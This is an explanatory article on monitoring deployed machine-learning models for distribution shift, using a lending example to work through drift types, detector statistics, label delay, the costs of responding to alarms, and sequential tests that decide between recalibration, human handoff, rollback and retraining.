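# From drift alarm to response: how monitoring systems choose among recalibration, human handoff and rollback

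## Drift, alarms and the available responses

Distribution shift, or drift, is a change in the data that a machine-learning model receives after deployment, or in how those data relate to the correct answers. A model learns its rule from past examples, and the rule works for new cases only to the extent that they resemble the old ones. When the resemblance weakens, the software usually keeps running without warning, because a model returns a score for any input in the right format. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently in this way.

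Operators run a monitor alongside the model. The monitor compares recent data with reference data from a period of normal operation and raises a drift alarm when the two differ by more than a set threshold. A person or a program must then choose an action. The response policy is the rule that maps alarms and other evidence to actions. Researchers have studied the alarm far more than the choice of action. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) found that work on detectors does not address what to do after an alarm, apart from an unstated assumption that it should trigger retraining.

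The running example in this section is a lender whose model reads an application (income, existing debts, credit history) and returns a probability that the applicant will default. The lender uses that probability to approve or decline the loan and set the interest rate, and learns months later whether the loan went bad. LendingClub, an American online lender, has public loan records that provide a real case. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate in the records rose from 15.6% to 23.3% between those years.

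### Kinds of shift

Let X stand for the features on an application and Y for the outcome, default or repayment. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, classifies shifts in the usual way, by which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose the lender begins to advertise to students. More applicants now have short credit histories, but applicants with a given history are as risky as before.

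In label shift, the proportions of the outcomes, P(Y), change while the distribution of features within each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, a recession might raise the share of borrowers who default without changing the profile of those who do. Each applicant's risk would still rise, because under Bayes' rule the higher default rate multiplies everyone's odds of default by the same factor. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, tied the assumption to problems in which the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Lending fits that description poorly, since income and debts mostly come before a default.

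Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation the model is trained to learn. For example, after rents rise, a debt load that borrowers used to manage comfortably may push many of them into default. In the strict version, P(X) does not change, so the loan applications look the same as before. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, 2023) call a change in P(Y | X) real drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift, and these names are also common.

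In subgroup shift, any of these changes affects only one part of the population. For example, if a large employer closes in a town that supplies 5% of the lender's applicants, the model's error rate there might double from 15% to 30%. The overall error rate would rise only from 15% to 15.75%, which is easy to miss.

Data corruption is a fault upstream of the model. For example, a data supplier might switch from annual to monthly income without notice, so that every applicant appears to earn a twelfth of the true figure. The monitor detects a change in P(X), but the applicants and their risks are the same. Sadeghian and colleagues treat adapting to such data as "an error rather than a repair".

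Real shifts usually change more than one thing at once. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives the example of an epidemic, which changes how many people have a disease while mutations change its symptoms. A recession could likewise bring the lender different applicants and also make familiar ones riskier. The model can also cause the shift. In an example from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts to approve loans by footwear. Once applicants learn this, they have a reason to buy Oxfords, and footwear stops predicting repayment.

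Drift also varies in timing. Hinder and colleagues distinguish abrupt changes, slower changes, and recurring changes in which an old distribution returns, for instance with the seasons.

### How a detector raises an alarm

Hinder and colleagues break drift detection into four stages. The detector selects windows of data, typically a reference window and a recent one. It then summarises each window, measures how much the summaries differ, and rescales the result so that a fixed threshold is meaningful.

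The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of those that Rabanser and colleagues evaluated, illustrates the procedure on a single feature. For example, a detector might monitor credit utilisation, the percentage of a borrower's credit limit already in use. Five applicants in the reference window have utilisations of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and five recent applicants have 25, 35, 55, 65 and 75. For each value, the detector calculates the share of each window at or below it. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

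| Utilisation | Reference share at or below | Recent share at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.4 | **0.6** |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The largest gap is 0.6. Two samples of five from the same population would show a gap at least that large about 36% of the time, so a detector with the usual 5% threshold raises no alarm. With fifty applicants in each window, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in ten million comparisons, and the detector would raise an alarm.

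A lender with twenty features runs twenty such tests. If each uses a 5% threshold, the lender should expect about one false alarm per round even when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues used the standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This makes small real shifts harder to catch. Other detectors test all features together. Some use a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones and signal drift if it succeeds.

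Lenders more often use the population stability index, or PSI. It sorts a feature into bins, commonly ten, and compares the share q of reference cases in each bin with the share r of recent cases:

PSI = Σ (r − q) ln(r / q)

The population stability index (PSI) is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. *CredWise* (2026) reports it for LendingClub features, with loans from 2007 to 2016 as the reference. The PSI for credit utilisation rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018, and the PSI for the interest rate rose from 0.074 to 0.153. A common alarm threshold is 0.2, which only the 2018 utilisation figure exceeds. The threshold is a convention. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that it lacks theoretical grounding, and *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) uses 0.25 instead.

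How well a fixed threshold separates drift from noise depends heavily on sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran several detectors for 30 simulated days on census data with no drift in them. With a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days on average when there were 200. Sampling noise explains most of this difference. Fifty records in ten bins leave about five per bin, and at that size noise alone gives a single feature an average PSI of roughly 0.18. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose threshold adjusts for sample size, averaged less than one false alarm in the 30 days at either size.

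All these detectors use only inputs, so they can detect covariate shift and many kinds of corruption, but not concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Detecting that requires outcomes. Solozobov confirmed this limitation on about 590,000 payment transactions with artificial drift, where his monitors caught every case of covariate drift but missed the concept drift.

### Label delay

Label delay is the time between a prediction and learning the correct answer. Customers usually report card fraud within days or weeks. A lender that counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within a year cannot fully score this January's decisions until next January. Solozobov calls this delay the blind period.

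*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) formalises the delay by giving every case an observation time, which is when its label arrives. Some cases never receive a label, including the lender's declined applicants, who have no loan to default on.

Sadeghian and colleagues describe the consequence of delayed labels as two clocks. Input checks reflect current data, while measures that need labels, especially accuracy, lag by the length of the delay. A lender can detect a broken income feed within the hour but may need most of a year to see that the relation between debt and default has changed.

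Early labels can also mislead. A loan that fails in its fourth month is labeled a default then, but a good loan can be labeled only at the end, so an early tally overstates the default rate. The LendingClub figures have a related problem. The public file keeps only loans whose outcome was settled when the data window closed, and Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise from 15.6% to 23.3% came from that selection and how much from riskier lending.

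### Calibration and discrimination

Once labels arrive, the model can turn out to be wrong in two different ways, in its calibration or in its discrimination. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about one in ten applicants with a 10% score will default. Discrimination is how well the model ranks applicants by risk, regardless of the probabilities it assigns. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

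If label shift alone raised the default rate from 15.6% to 23.3%, every applicant's odds of default would rise by a factor of about 1.64. A true risk of 10% would become 15%, and a true risk of 30% would become 41%. The old scores would all be too low, but they would still rank the applicants in the same order.

The LendingClub models behaved much like this. One of them, a gradient-boosting model (an ensemble of decision trees), had an AUROC of 0.652 on 2013 loans it had not seen and 0.659 on 2016 loans. Its ranking was weak in both years but had not got worse, while its predicted probabilities had become less accurate. Shoeibi and colleagues sorted predictions into ten equal groups and averaged the gap between predicted and actual default rates. For the 2016 loans, the average gap was 7 to 8 percentage points across their models, about the size of the rise in the default rate. Adding a single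 constant to each model's log-odds cut the average gap to between 0.5 and 3 points. They chose the constant using the 2016 default rate, which a lender in 2016 would not yet have had.

Which kind of failure matters depends on how the lender uses the score. If it approves the safest 70% of applicants and charges them all the same rate, it needs only the ranking to be correct. If it sets each borrower's rate by predicted risk, underestimates of risk lead it to charge too little interest.

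### The responses

Lamaakal and colleagues list seven actions a system can take. Some limit the damage while the fault remains, and others repair the model or undo an earlier change to it.

| Response | What it changes | What it needs | Contains, repairs or undoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing | Grounds for thinking the shift harmless | None of these |
| Recalibrate | The probabilities, not the model beneath | Some recent labels | Repairs calibration |
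| Adapt at test time | The model's parameters, in small steps | Recent inputs, without labels | May repair the model, or damage it |
| Buy labels | The evidence about the model | Money, and answers that already exist | None directly; informs the other choices |
| Hand off | Who decides, for some or all cases | Reviewers or a simpler fallback rule | Contains harm |
| Roll back | The version in service | A saved and validated earlier version | Undoes a bad update |
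| Retrain | The whole model | Enough labels from after the shift | Repairs the model |

Buying labels works better in some fields than in others. An expert can often label a medical image the same day, but a lender can't pay to find out sooner whether a loan will default. The most it can buy is an underwriter's second opinion on the file.

Sadeghian and colleagues use a shorter list that includes an action they call an alert, in which the current model stays in service while the system notifies a person and increases monitoring. This corresponds to doing nothing in the table, with extra monitoring. An alert differs from the drift alarm that precedes it because it is a response to that alarm.

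Such a list runs roughly from the least effort (doing nothing) to the most (retraining), but the right response depends on what has gone wrong, so moving along the list as the evidence gets worse can lead to the wrong choice. If a recession raises every applicant's odds of default, recalibration may be all the lender needs, although it takes less effort than most of the other actions. A rollback would bring back a model fitted to data from an even earlier, stronger economy. But if the lender retrained last week on records with monthly incomes in the annual column, a rollback would remove the fault as soon as the old version was back in service, whereas recalibration would leave applicants in the wrong order of risk.

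If the income feed is currently broken, none of the responses in the table will fix it. Retraining would fit the model to the faulty data, and the earlier version would read the same wrong incomes. Engineers have to repair the feed, and until they do, the lender can send applications to its underwriters. Handoff is often combined with a slower remedy in this way. In the controller that Lamaakal and colleagues built, a failed safety check triggers handoff immediately and schedules a rollback or retraining for when either is feasible.

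## Why an alarm does not settle what to do

When the population stability index for credit utilisation passes 0.2, the lender learns that recent applicants differ from the reference group, but not whether the model's decisions have got worse, what caused the change, which response would help, or who has the authority to choose one. The lender has to find these answers elsewhere. Harm shows up in outcomes, which arrive late. The cause may lie in a supplier's data feed or the lender's own advertising, which the monitor does not cover. Only the lender's management can decide who may suspend automatic approvals.

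Researchers usually judge a detector by its detection delay, the time between a shift and the alarm, and by how often it raises false alarms. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that this leaves out the value of the response. That omission mattered in *RESCUE* (2026), which tested monitors meant to warn when a robot was failing its task. The robots ran on models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitors met the detection and timing criteria in 61 of 75 verdicts, but in 15 comparisons of cost, no monitor did better than never intervening, and only five did better than random alarms at the same rate. Responding to alarms with a scripted recovery routine, instead of immediately stopping and resetting the robot, cut the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. These monitors predict the failure of single tasks, so the figures do not carry over to drift in a lender's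 data, but a drift detector could also score well and still lose money.

Few published monitoring techniques deal with what to do after an alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, more than half of them from outside the academic literature, and sorted the techniques it found into six stages, from defining a monitor to responding to a problem. The response stage included only two techniques: guardrails that block unacceptable output, and automated retraining. Both usually run as predefined actions, whatever caused the problem. The sources most often reported difficulty tracing a fault to its root cause (31 of 94), but few offered direct help with it.

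### What an alarm is worth

A single alarm can be weak evidence of harm, even if the detector catches most harmful shifts. Suppose a company monitors 40 models for 50 weeks, or 2,000 model-weeks, and a harmful shift is present in 1% of them, or 20. The detector catches 90% of those, or 18. It also raises an alarm in 5% of the other 1,980 model-weeks, or 99, because of noise or a harmless change in the data. Of the 117 alarms, 18, or about 15%, indicate a harmful shift.

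Let p be that probability, C the cost of acting, and H the loss that the action would prevent if the shift is harmful. Acting pays on average when

pH > C, or H > C / p

With p = 18/117, H must be more than 6.5 times C.

Suppose two lenders have the same detector, get the same alarm and receive the same number of applications. Having underwriters review a week's applications by hand would cost each lender $20,000, which is worth paying only if the review would prevent more than $130,000 of losses in a harmful week. The first lender finances cars and would lose $500,000 from a harmful shift, so the review would save it about $77,000 on average and it should go ahead. The second makes small personal loans and would lose $60,000, so the review would save it about $9,000 on average, less than half the price of the review.

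The second lender still has cheaper options. Having an analyst check the data feeds for a day might cost $1,000, and the check would need to prevent a loss of only $6,500. The costs that Lamaakal and colleagues assigned to the actions in their controller vary even more: 0.2 units for recalibration, 0.3 for handoff, 1.5 for rollback and 12 for retraining. At a 15% chance of harm, recalibration needs to prevent a loss of only 1.3 units, while retraining needs to prevent 78. H also differs between actions, since recalibration can prevent only the losses that come from wrong probabilities.

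A better detector changes the sum, though some improvements help much more than others.

| Weeks with harmful shift | Harmful shifts caught | False alarms in other weeks | Alarms that mean harm | Loss prevented must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% | 6.5 × cost |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | 17% | 6.0 × cost |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% | 2.1 × cost |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.5 × cost |

Catching nearly every harmful shift barely helps, because false alarms still far outnumber the real ones. The last row uses the same detector as the first, but in a less stable business, where its alarms are more than four times as likely to mean harm. No benchmark of the detector could reveal this difference, so the operator has to estimate the base rate from its own records of past alarms and their outcomes. Few operators will have these records in good order.

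A second check can also change the answer. If it had the same 90% and 5% rates as the first, and their errors were unrelated, two positive results would raise the chance of harm to 77% and lower the bar for acting to 1.3 times the cost. Two checks on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, the best response to an alarm is often to run an inexpensive check before taking an expensive action.

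### How engineers treat alarms

In practice, engineers ignore many alarms. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who ran models in production, in fields from banking to autonomous vehicles. When discussing data errors, the engineers complained most often about alerts that went off while the model was performing adequately. One engineer typically ignored most alerts and guessed that 90% needed no immediate action. At another company, new staff so dreaded their first week on call that the team paired each of them with a colleague. The company had also built a tool to track which alerts people acted on, so that it could cut down on the others.

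With odds like those in the worked example, ignoring any one alert is often reasonable. But teams that make a habit of it also ignore the alerts that matter, and some silence alerts altogether. A company that ignored all 117 alarms in the example would avoid 99 pointless investigations but miss 18 harmful weeks.

Besides dealing with false alarms, the engineers said it was hard to tell which response was right. They distinguished hard errors, such as swapped columns or a negative age, from soft errors, such as a few missing values, and from drift, and said that these called for different responses. An engineer in finance kept drift metrics mainly to explain falls in performance afterwards, and doubted that the metrics could prevent them.

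Newer, less detailed evidence points the same way. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, some of whom complained of false alarms and fatigue. About 40% said they took three days or more to identify and fix a problem in production. This figure is a rough guide, because it covers crashes and slow responses as well as drift, and the researchers recruited mostly through LinkedIn and a paid panel. When asked what they wanted from monitoring tools, respondents chose recommended fixes slightly more often than automatic ones (12% of selections against 10%).

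Thirty of the 94 sources in the 2026 review reported gaps in skills or organisation, including unclear responsibility for acting on what a monitor detects. Naveed and colleagues also concluded that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often increases investigation work without improving the response.

### Plans made before the alarm

Factories faced this problem long before people monitored machine learning models. A control chart plots a measurement from a production process, such as the diameter of a part, against limits that it should rarely cross when nothing is wrong. A point outside the limits is an out-of-control signal, the counterpart of a drift alarm. Factories can also get more signals than they can handle. Bzik (2024), in a column for the standards organisation ASTM, listed reasons that also apply to model monitoring: one fault that affects many measurements at once,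 very frequent data, and many charts that each carry some risk of a false signal.

The usual remedy is an out-of-control action plan, a flow chart that staff attach to the control chart. Uniparthenope's *Out of Control Action Plan*, a set of Italian university course notes, divides the plan into three parts. The activator is the signal that starts the procedure. The checkpoints are possible causes, ordered by likelihood or ease of checking. Each terminator is the action that removes one cause.

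For the lender, the activator might be a jump in the index for income. The first checkpoint would be whether the supplier has changed its units, since an analyst can find out in minutes. If it has, the terminator is to repair the feed, and underwriters take over until it is fixed. The next checkpoint might be whether a new advertising campaign has brought in different applicants. If so, the plan could be to watch the model more closely but leave it unchanged until outcomes arrive.

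Some alarms have causes that need no repair. *Remedial actions*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, lists chance, measurement glitches and recording errors as reasons to discard the measurement and leave the process alone. An action plan that lists such causes gives staff a legitimate way to do nothing, when they would otherwise silence the alert.

ASTM's standard for control charts places the plans at the stage when a process is already stable and staff know some of its recurring faults. A new fault still needs an investigation. Shankar and colleagues found that most of the bugs their engineers described seemed to be one-offs, though with similar symptoms, so the checkpoints in a plan may fail to identify the fault more often for a model than for a lathe.

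Several clinical papers from 2026 recommend that hospitals have something close to an action plan. Gourishankar and Shalhout (2026), in *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease*, argue that monitoring becomes useful only when a hospital defines its triggers and responses in advance. They suggest two or three conditions that automatically prompt a review, such as a sustained decline in calibration. A standing group would decide among recalibration, workflow changes, patient outreach and suspending the model. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, want the response to start when deterioration becomes clinically meaningful, which is a stricter test than a change in the data.

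Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, give the fullest account of the response. They name five roles for the group in charge: a clinician, a data scientist or engineer, a statistician, a regulatory specialist and a representative of patients. In their hypothetical case, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, loses calibration in patients aged 70 and over. The group switches off alerts for those patients while ordinary care continues. It finds that a change in hospital routine has altered the timing of the model's inputs, and engineers recalibrate the model within limits agreed beforehand. The new version then runs for seven days before clinicians see its output.

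Fosset and colleagues also explain why even a real loss of performance does not determine what to do. If clinicians already override the predictions that have gone wrong, patients may be no worse off. A model can also stay accurate while clinicians stop acting on it, and then its benefit disappears without a drift alarm.

All three papers are arguments or reviews, and none tests whether hospitals with such a plan do better than those without one. The case for planning ahead rests on reasoning and on customary practice in industry.

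### Retraining on every alarm

The obvious objection is that a program could retrain the model whenever an alarm goes off, with no meetings or flow charts, and the result might be good enough.

For some systems, retraining at every alarm is probably reasonable. Many of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed were not worried about slow, natural drift, because they retrained often. One company retrained every day, partly to avoid having to decide when a model had gone stale. Other schedules ranged from hourly to every few months, and nobody reported a scientific method for choosing one. Scheduled retraining makes the alarm irrelevant, but it has the same appeal as retraining at every alarm. If a run costs $50 in computing and staff time, an alarm with a 15% chance of harm justifies it when a harmful shift would cost more than about $333, and a false alarm wastes only $50. In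 the experiments by Sadeghian and colleagues, policies that retrained heavily performed best when retraining was cheap.

Cheap computing does not make it practical to retrain on every alarm, however, because in medicine much of the work comes after training. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) expect each update to have a responsible approver, an audit trail and a rollback plan, with revalidation where the change warrants it. They treat retraining as an option once staff have investigated the root cause. A hospital that retrained on every alarm could spend much of its effort approving models it did not need.

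Labels must also arrive promptly. An engineer who had worked on recommender systems learned almost at once whether users clicked on a suggestion, whereas one in finance waited at least two weeks for feedback and sometimes got none. A fast detector can make the problem worse by triggering retraining before much new data has accumulated. If a program retrains on the past year of data one week after an abrupt shift, only about 2% of the examples come from after the shift, and the new model will closely resemble the old one. The lender has even less to train on, because none of that week's loans has an outcome yet. Sadeghian and colleagues describe CALIPER, a method that uses unlabelled data to test whether enough data has accumulated since the shift to make retraining worthwhile.

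Retraining also requires sound data. Shankar and colleagues distinguish natural drift from unnatural drift, where data are missing or corrupted, and the engineers used frequent retraining to address only natural drift. It is less clear how much corrupted data hurt a retraining policy in practice. Sadeghian and colleagues built a data stream to show the danger of corruption, but retraining policies still beat their more cautious policy on it. Retraining can also leave part of the system unchanged. One engineer described a feature that sorted a number into fixed ranges. The ranges became useless as the data changed, and refitting the model would not have updated them.

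Even with cheap computing, prompt labels and accurate records, retraining can still be dangerous because the model may have influenced the outcomes it learns from. Fosset and colleagues describe a sepsis model whose warnings lead doctors to treat high-risk patients early. More of those patients survive, so a model retrained on the new records may underestimate the risk to similar patients. The lender faces a similar problem because it sees outcomes only for loans it made. If underwriters approve risky-looking applicants only when they know something reassuring that is not in the data, the next model will underestimate the risk of lending to such applicants.

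## Measuring whether a shift does harm

To decide whether a shift is harmful, the lender has to tell a real deterioration in the model from an unlucky run of loans. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that raises an alarm only when labelled cases show that the model's error has risen by more than an amount the operator chose in advance.

### A sequential test for harm

The operator starts by choosing a loss, a score for each prediction that runs from 0 to 1. A lender that only approves or declines might count each wrong decision as 1 and each right one as 0. A lender that prices loans by predicted risk would do better with the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, because it also rises when calibration gets worse. The loss needs an upper limit because, without one, no number of good loans would rule out a terrible average. A lender that wants to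 track dollars therefore has to cap the amount counted for each loan.

A model's risk is its expected loss on cases from a given population. Suppose the lender's model was wrong on 15% of 1,000 old loans held out of training. The true source risk, R_S, could be somewhat higher, so the lender calculates an upper confidence bound on it, U_S. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 cases gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, which would put U_S at about 17.5%. The lender also sets a tolerance, ε, of 5 percentage points, which is the increase in error it will accept.

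As outcomes arrive for new loans, the test tracks the running target risk, which is the average risk over all t loans since monitoring began:

R_T(t) = (1/t) × (sum of the expected losses on loans 1 to t)

The lender can't observe this quantity, but it can average the losses so far and subtract a margin to get a lower confidence bound, L(t). The alarm condition is

L(t) > U_S + ε

In the example, the lower bound on recent error has to exceed 22.5%. The test allows each loan to come from a different distribution, so it works for both gradual drift and sudden shifts, and the lender doesn't need to know which is happening. An operator can also replace the threshold with a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 20%.

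An alarm is false if the running risk has never exceeded R_S + ε. A false alarm can happen only if L(t) rises above the true running risk at some point or if U_S lies below the true source risk. If the lender allows a 2.5% chance of each, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%.

### Why continuous checking does not inflate false alarms

That guarantee would fail with ordinary confidence bounds. A 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at one sample size, fixed in advance. If a lender recalculates it after every outcome, each check is another opportunity for error, and over a long enough period a false alarm is practically certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this by simulating coin flips with a bound meant to fail 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once per sequence, but when they checked it repeatedly as each sequence grew to 1,000 flips,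 the share of sequences with at least one failure soon passed 10%.

Their test instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with the stated probability:

P( L(t) ≤ R_T(t) for every t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the chance of failure that the operator accepts. Because the statement covers every t, the lender can check every day and stop at any time.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who tests the claim that the error rate is at most 20%. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on every loan, multiplying the money by 1.8 if the model is wrong and by 0.8 if it is right. At an error rate of exactly 20% the bet is fair, since 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and at a lower rate the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The lender can therefore reject the claim at the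 5% level if the gambler reaches $20 on any day. This typically takes about 30 loans if the true error rate is 40%, and about 150 if it is 30%.

The gambler plays the game against every possible error rate, and the rates against which the gambler reaches $20 are discarded. The lowest remaining rate is the lower bound. Podkopaev and Ramdas's version also adjusts the size of the bet to past results. It assumes that the average loss stays constant, so for drifting data they use another confidence sequence, the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which allows the average to change.

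### Harmful and benign shifts in practice

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it corrupted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Over 50 runs per condition, blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently trigger the alarm. Moving them within the frame did, and five newly trained networks gave the same result. To a person, moving a digit is arguably the mildest of these changes, so the visible size of a shift was a poor guide to its harm.

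They also showed that a detector that looks for any change at all can fail to distinguish harmful shifts from milder ones, and can miss harm that was present from the start. They simulated a population with two overlapping classes and used a classifier built for the case where 25% of the population belongs to class 1. Its error rate there is about 13%. In one run they gradually raised the share of class 1 from 10% to 45%, which takes the error to about 18%. In another they raised it from 50% to 85%, which takes the error from about 19% to 29%. Only the second shift does serious harm, but a conformal test martingale, a method that accumulates evidence that the data no longer come from one distribution, behaved much the same in both runs. When the share was 75% from the first day, the error was about 26%, twice the original rate, but the martingale did not grow because nothing changed after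 monitoring began. The risk test can detect this harm because it compares new data with the source risk.

The risk test has a different weakness: a long good record delays its detection of a recent failure. Suppose the lender's error rate jumps from 15% to 30%. The running average takes 500 more loans to pass 20% if the jump comes after 1,000 loans, and 5,000 more if it comes after 10,000. Any allowance for chance would lengthen these delays.

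Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any test does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) builds a second confidence sequence that starts from the newest case and works backwards. For harmful shifts, the method signals a change when the lower bound from recent data rises above the upper bound from the whole record. Once the record before the change is long enough, extending it does not increase the paper's bound on the expected delay. In one simulated run, the average of a noisy measurement rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the method detected the rise at observation 1,264. The delay grows with the inverse square of the size of the change, so a rise in error half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

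With either remedy, the lender can no longer cap the chance of ever having a false alarm, only how often false alarms occur. If each of Shekhar and Ramdas's sequences has a 0.1% chance of failure, the average wait for a false alarm is at least about 500 observations.

### How many labels a risk bound needs

The tests described so far keep the model in service until the data show that it has become worse. A hospital might prefer the opposite rule, which lets the model make automatic decisions only while the data show that its risk is acceptable. This rule requires an upper bound on risk, which Lamaakal and colleagues use to decide whether their controller may keep predicting.

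Suppose the operator picks n cases at random from a recent window, obtains their labels and finds an average loss r. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the window's true risk R exceeds r by a margin m or more:

P( R ≥ r + m ) ≤ exp(−2nm²)

For a single check at a sample size chosen beforehand, setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives m = √( log(1/δ) / 2n ), where log is the natural logarithm. To make the bound hold at every sample size, Lamaakal and colleagues divide δ among the sample sizes and give each one the share

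δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly δ, and the chance that the bound fails at any sample size is at most δ. Replacing δ with δₙ in the margin for a single check gives

m(n) = √( log(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

With δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Labels | Margin for one planned check | Margin valid at every sample size | Upper bound if 10% of labelled cases are errors |
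|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.173 | 0.336 | 0.436 |
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.252 | 0.352 |
| 200 | 0.087 | 0.188 | 0.288 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.126 | 0.226 |
| 850 | 0.042 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.068 | 0.168 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.145 |

Even after 100 labels without an error, the operator can conclude only that the risk is below about 25%. Certifying a risk below 20% takes about 850 labels if the observed error is 10% and about 4,000 if it is 15%, because halving the margin between the observed error and the limit requires more than four times as many labels. With few labels, the data for many models will prove neither harm nor safety. What happens to those models depends on whether the operator requires proof of harm to intervene or proof of safety to keep them running.

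Lamaakal and colleagues need even more labels because their window moves and each new window is another chance of error, so they also divide δ over time. By the thousandth window, the requirement rises from 850 labels to about 1,630. They set the cost of a label at 0.05 units, so even 850 labels would cost 42.5 units, more than three retrainings. Their controller's total reported cost on a stream of pathology images was 24.6 units, less than the cost of 500 labels. Either that total leaves out the labels used to compute the bound, or the controller used fewer labels than the formula requires at a 10% error rate.

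Tighter bounds require far fewer labels. The simple formula wastes labels partly because of how it divides the failure probability δ. Shekhar and Ramdas quote a confidence sequence for Gaussian data that uses δ more efficiently. Rescaled for losses between 0 and 1, it cuts the 850 labels to about 380. The rest of the waste comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable case, an error rate near 50%. The betting method needs fewer labels because it adapts to the lower variability at 10%. If the gambler divides the first dollar evenly among bets on every possible error rate, about 160 labels are enough to certify a risk below 20%, and 100 labels without an error give a bound of about 7% instead of 25%. Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise found that their most powerful tests used betting bounds. An operator with expensive labels has little reason to use the simple formula, except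 that it fits on one line and is easy to audit.

Random sampling is necessary whichever formula is used. Reviewers who label the cases that look most suspicious will probably overstate the risk, and those who label the easy ones will understate it. Even a random sample of the lender's loans leaves out the good borrowers the lender wrongly declined.

Certifying small groups also requires more data overall. The lender would need outcomes on about 17,000 loans to collect 850 labels from a town that supplies 5% of its borrowers, unless it can sample more heavily there.

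### Monitoring without labels

Where labels are missing or very late, the operator can try to estimate errors from the inputs. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to do this in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They trained a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the main model's error on a given input. Such estimators are usually inaccurate, so the method relies only on their ability to separate high-error cases from the rest.

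Using old labelled data, the operator chooses a cut-off for what counts as a high error and another for when the estimator flags a case. The pair should catch as many high-error cases as possible while keeping false flags below a set share of all flags, 20% in the experiments. In production, the monitor counts flags. Some high-error cases escape the estimator, so the true share of high errors is at least the share of cases that are both flagged and truly bad:

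share of high errors now ≥ share flagged now − share falsely flagged now

Without labels, the operator can't measure the last term. The method instead uses the share of cases falsely flagged in the old data, which is valid only if that share has not risen. With margins for sampling error, this gives a lower bound that can trigger an alarm.

Suppose the estimator flagged 20% of old applications, and 4% of all applications were false flags. It now flags 30%. If false flags are still at 4%, at least 26% of applications have high errors, compared with the 16% that were correctly flagged before. If false flags have risen to 14%, the correctly flagged share is still 16%. The monitor can't distinguish these two cases from its inputs. When Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption on labeled data, it held only about half the time, although the violations were small, often below one percentage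 point.

Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged can defeat the method altogether, because the estimator flags the same share of applications while errors increase.

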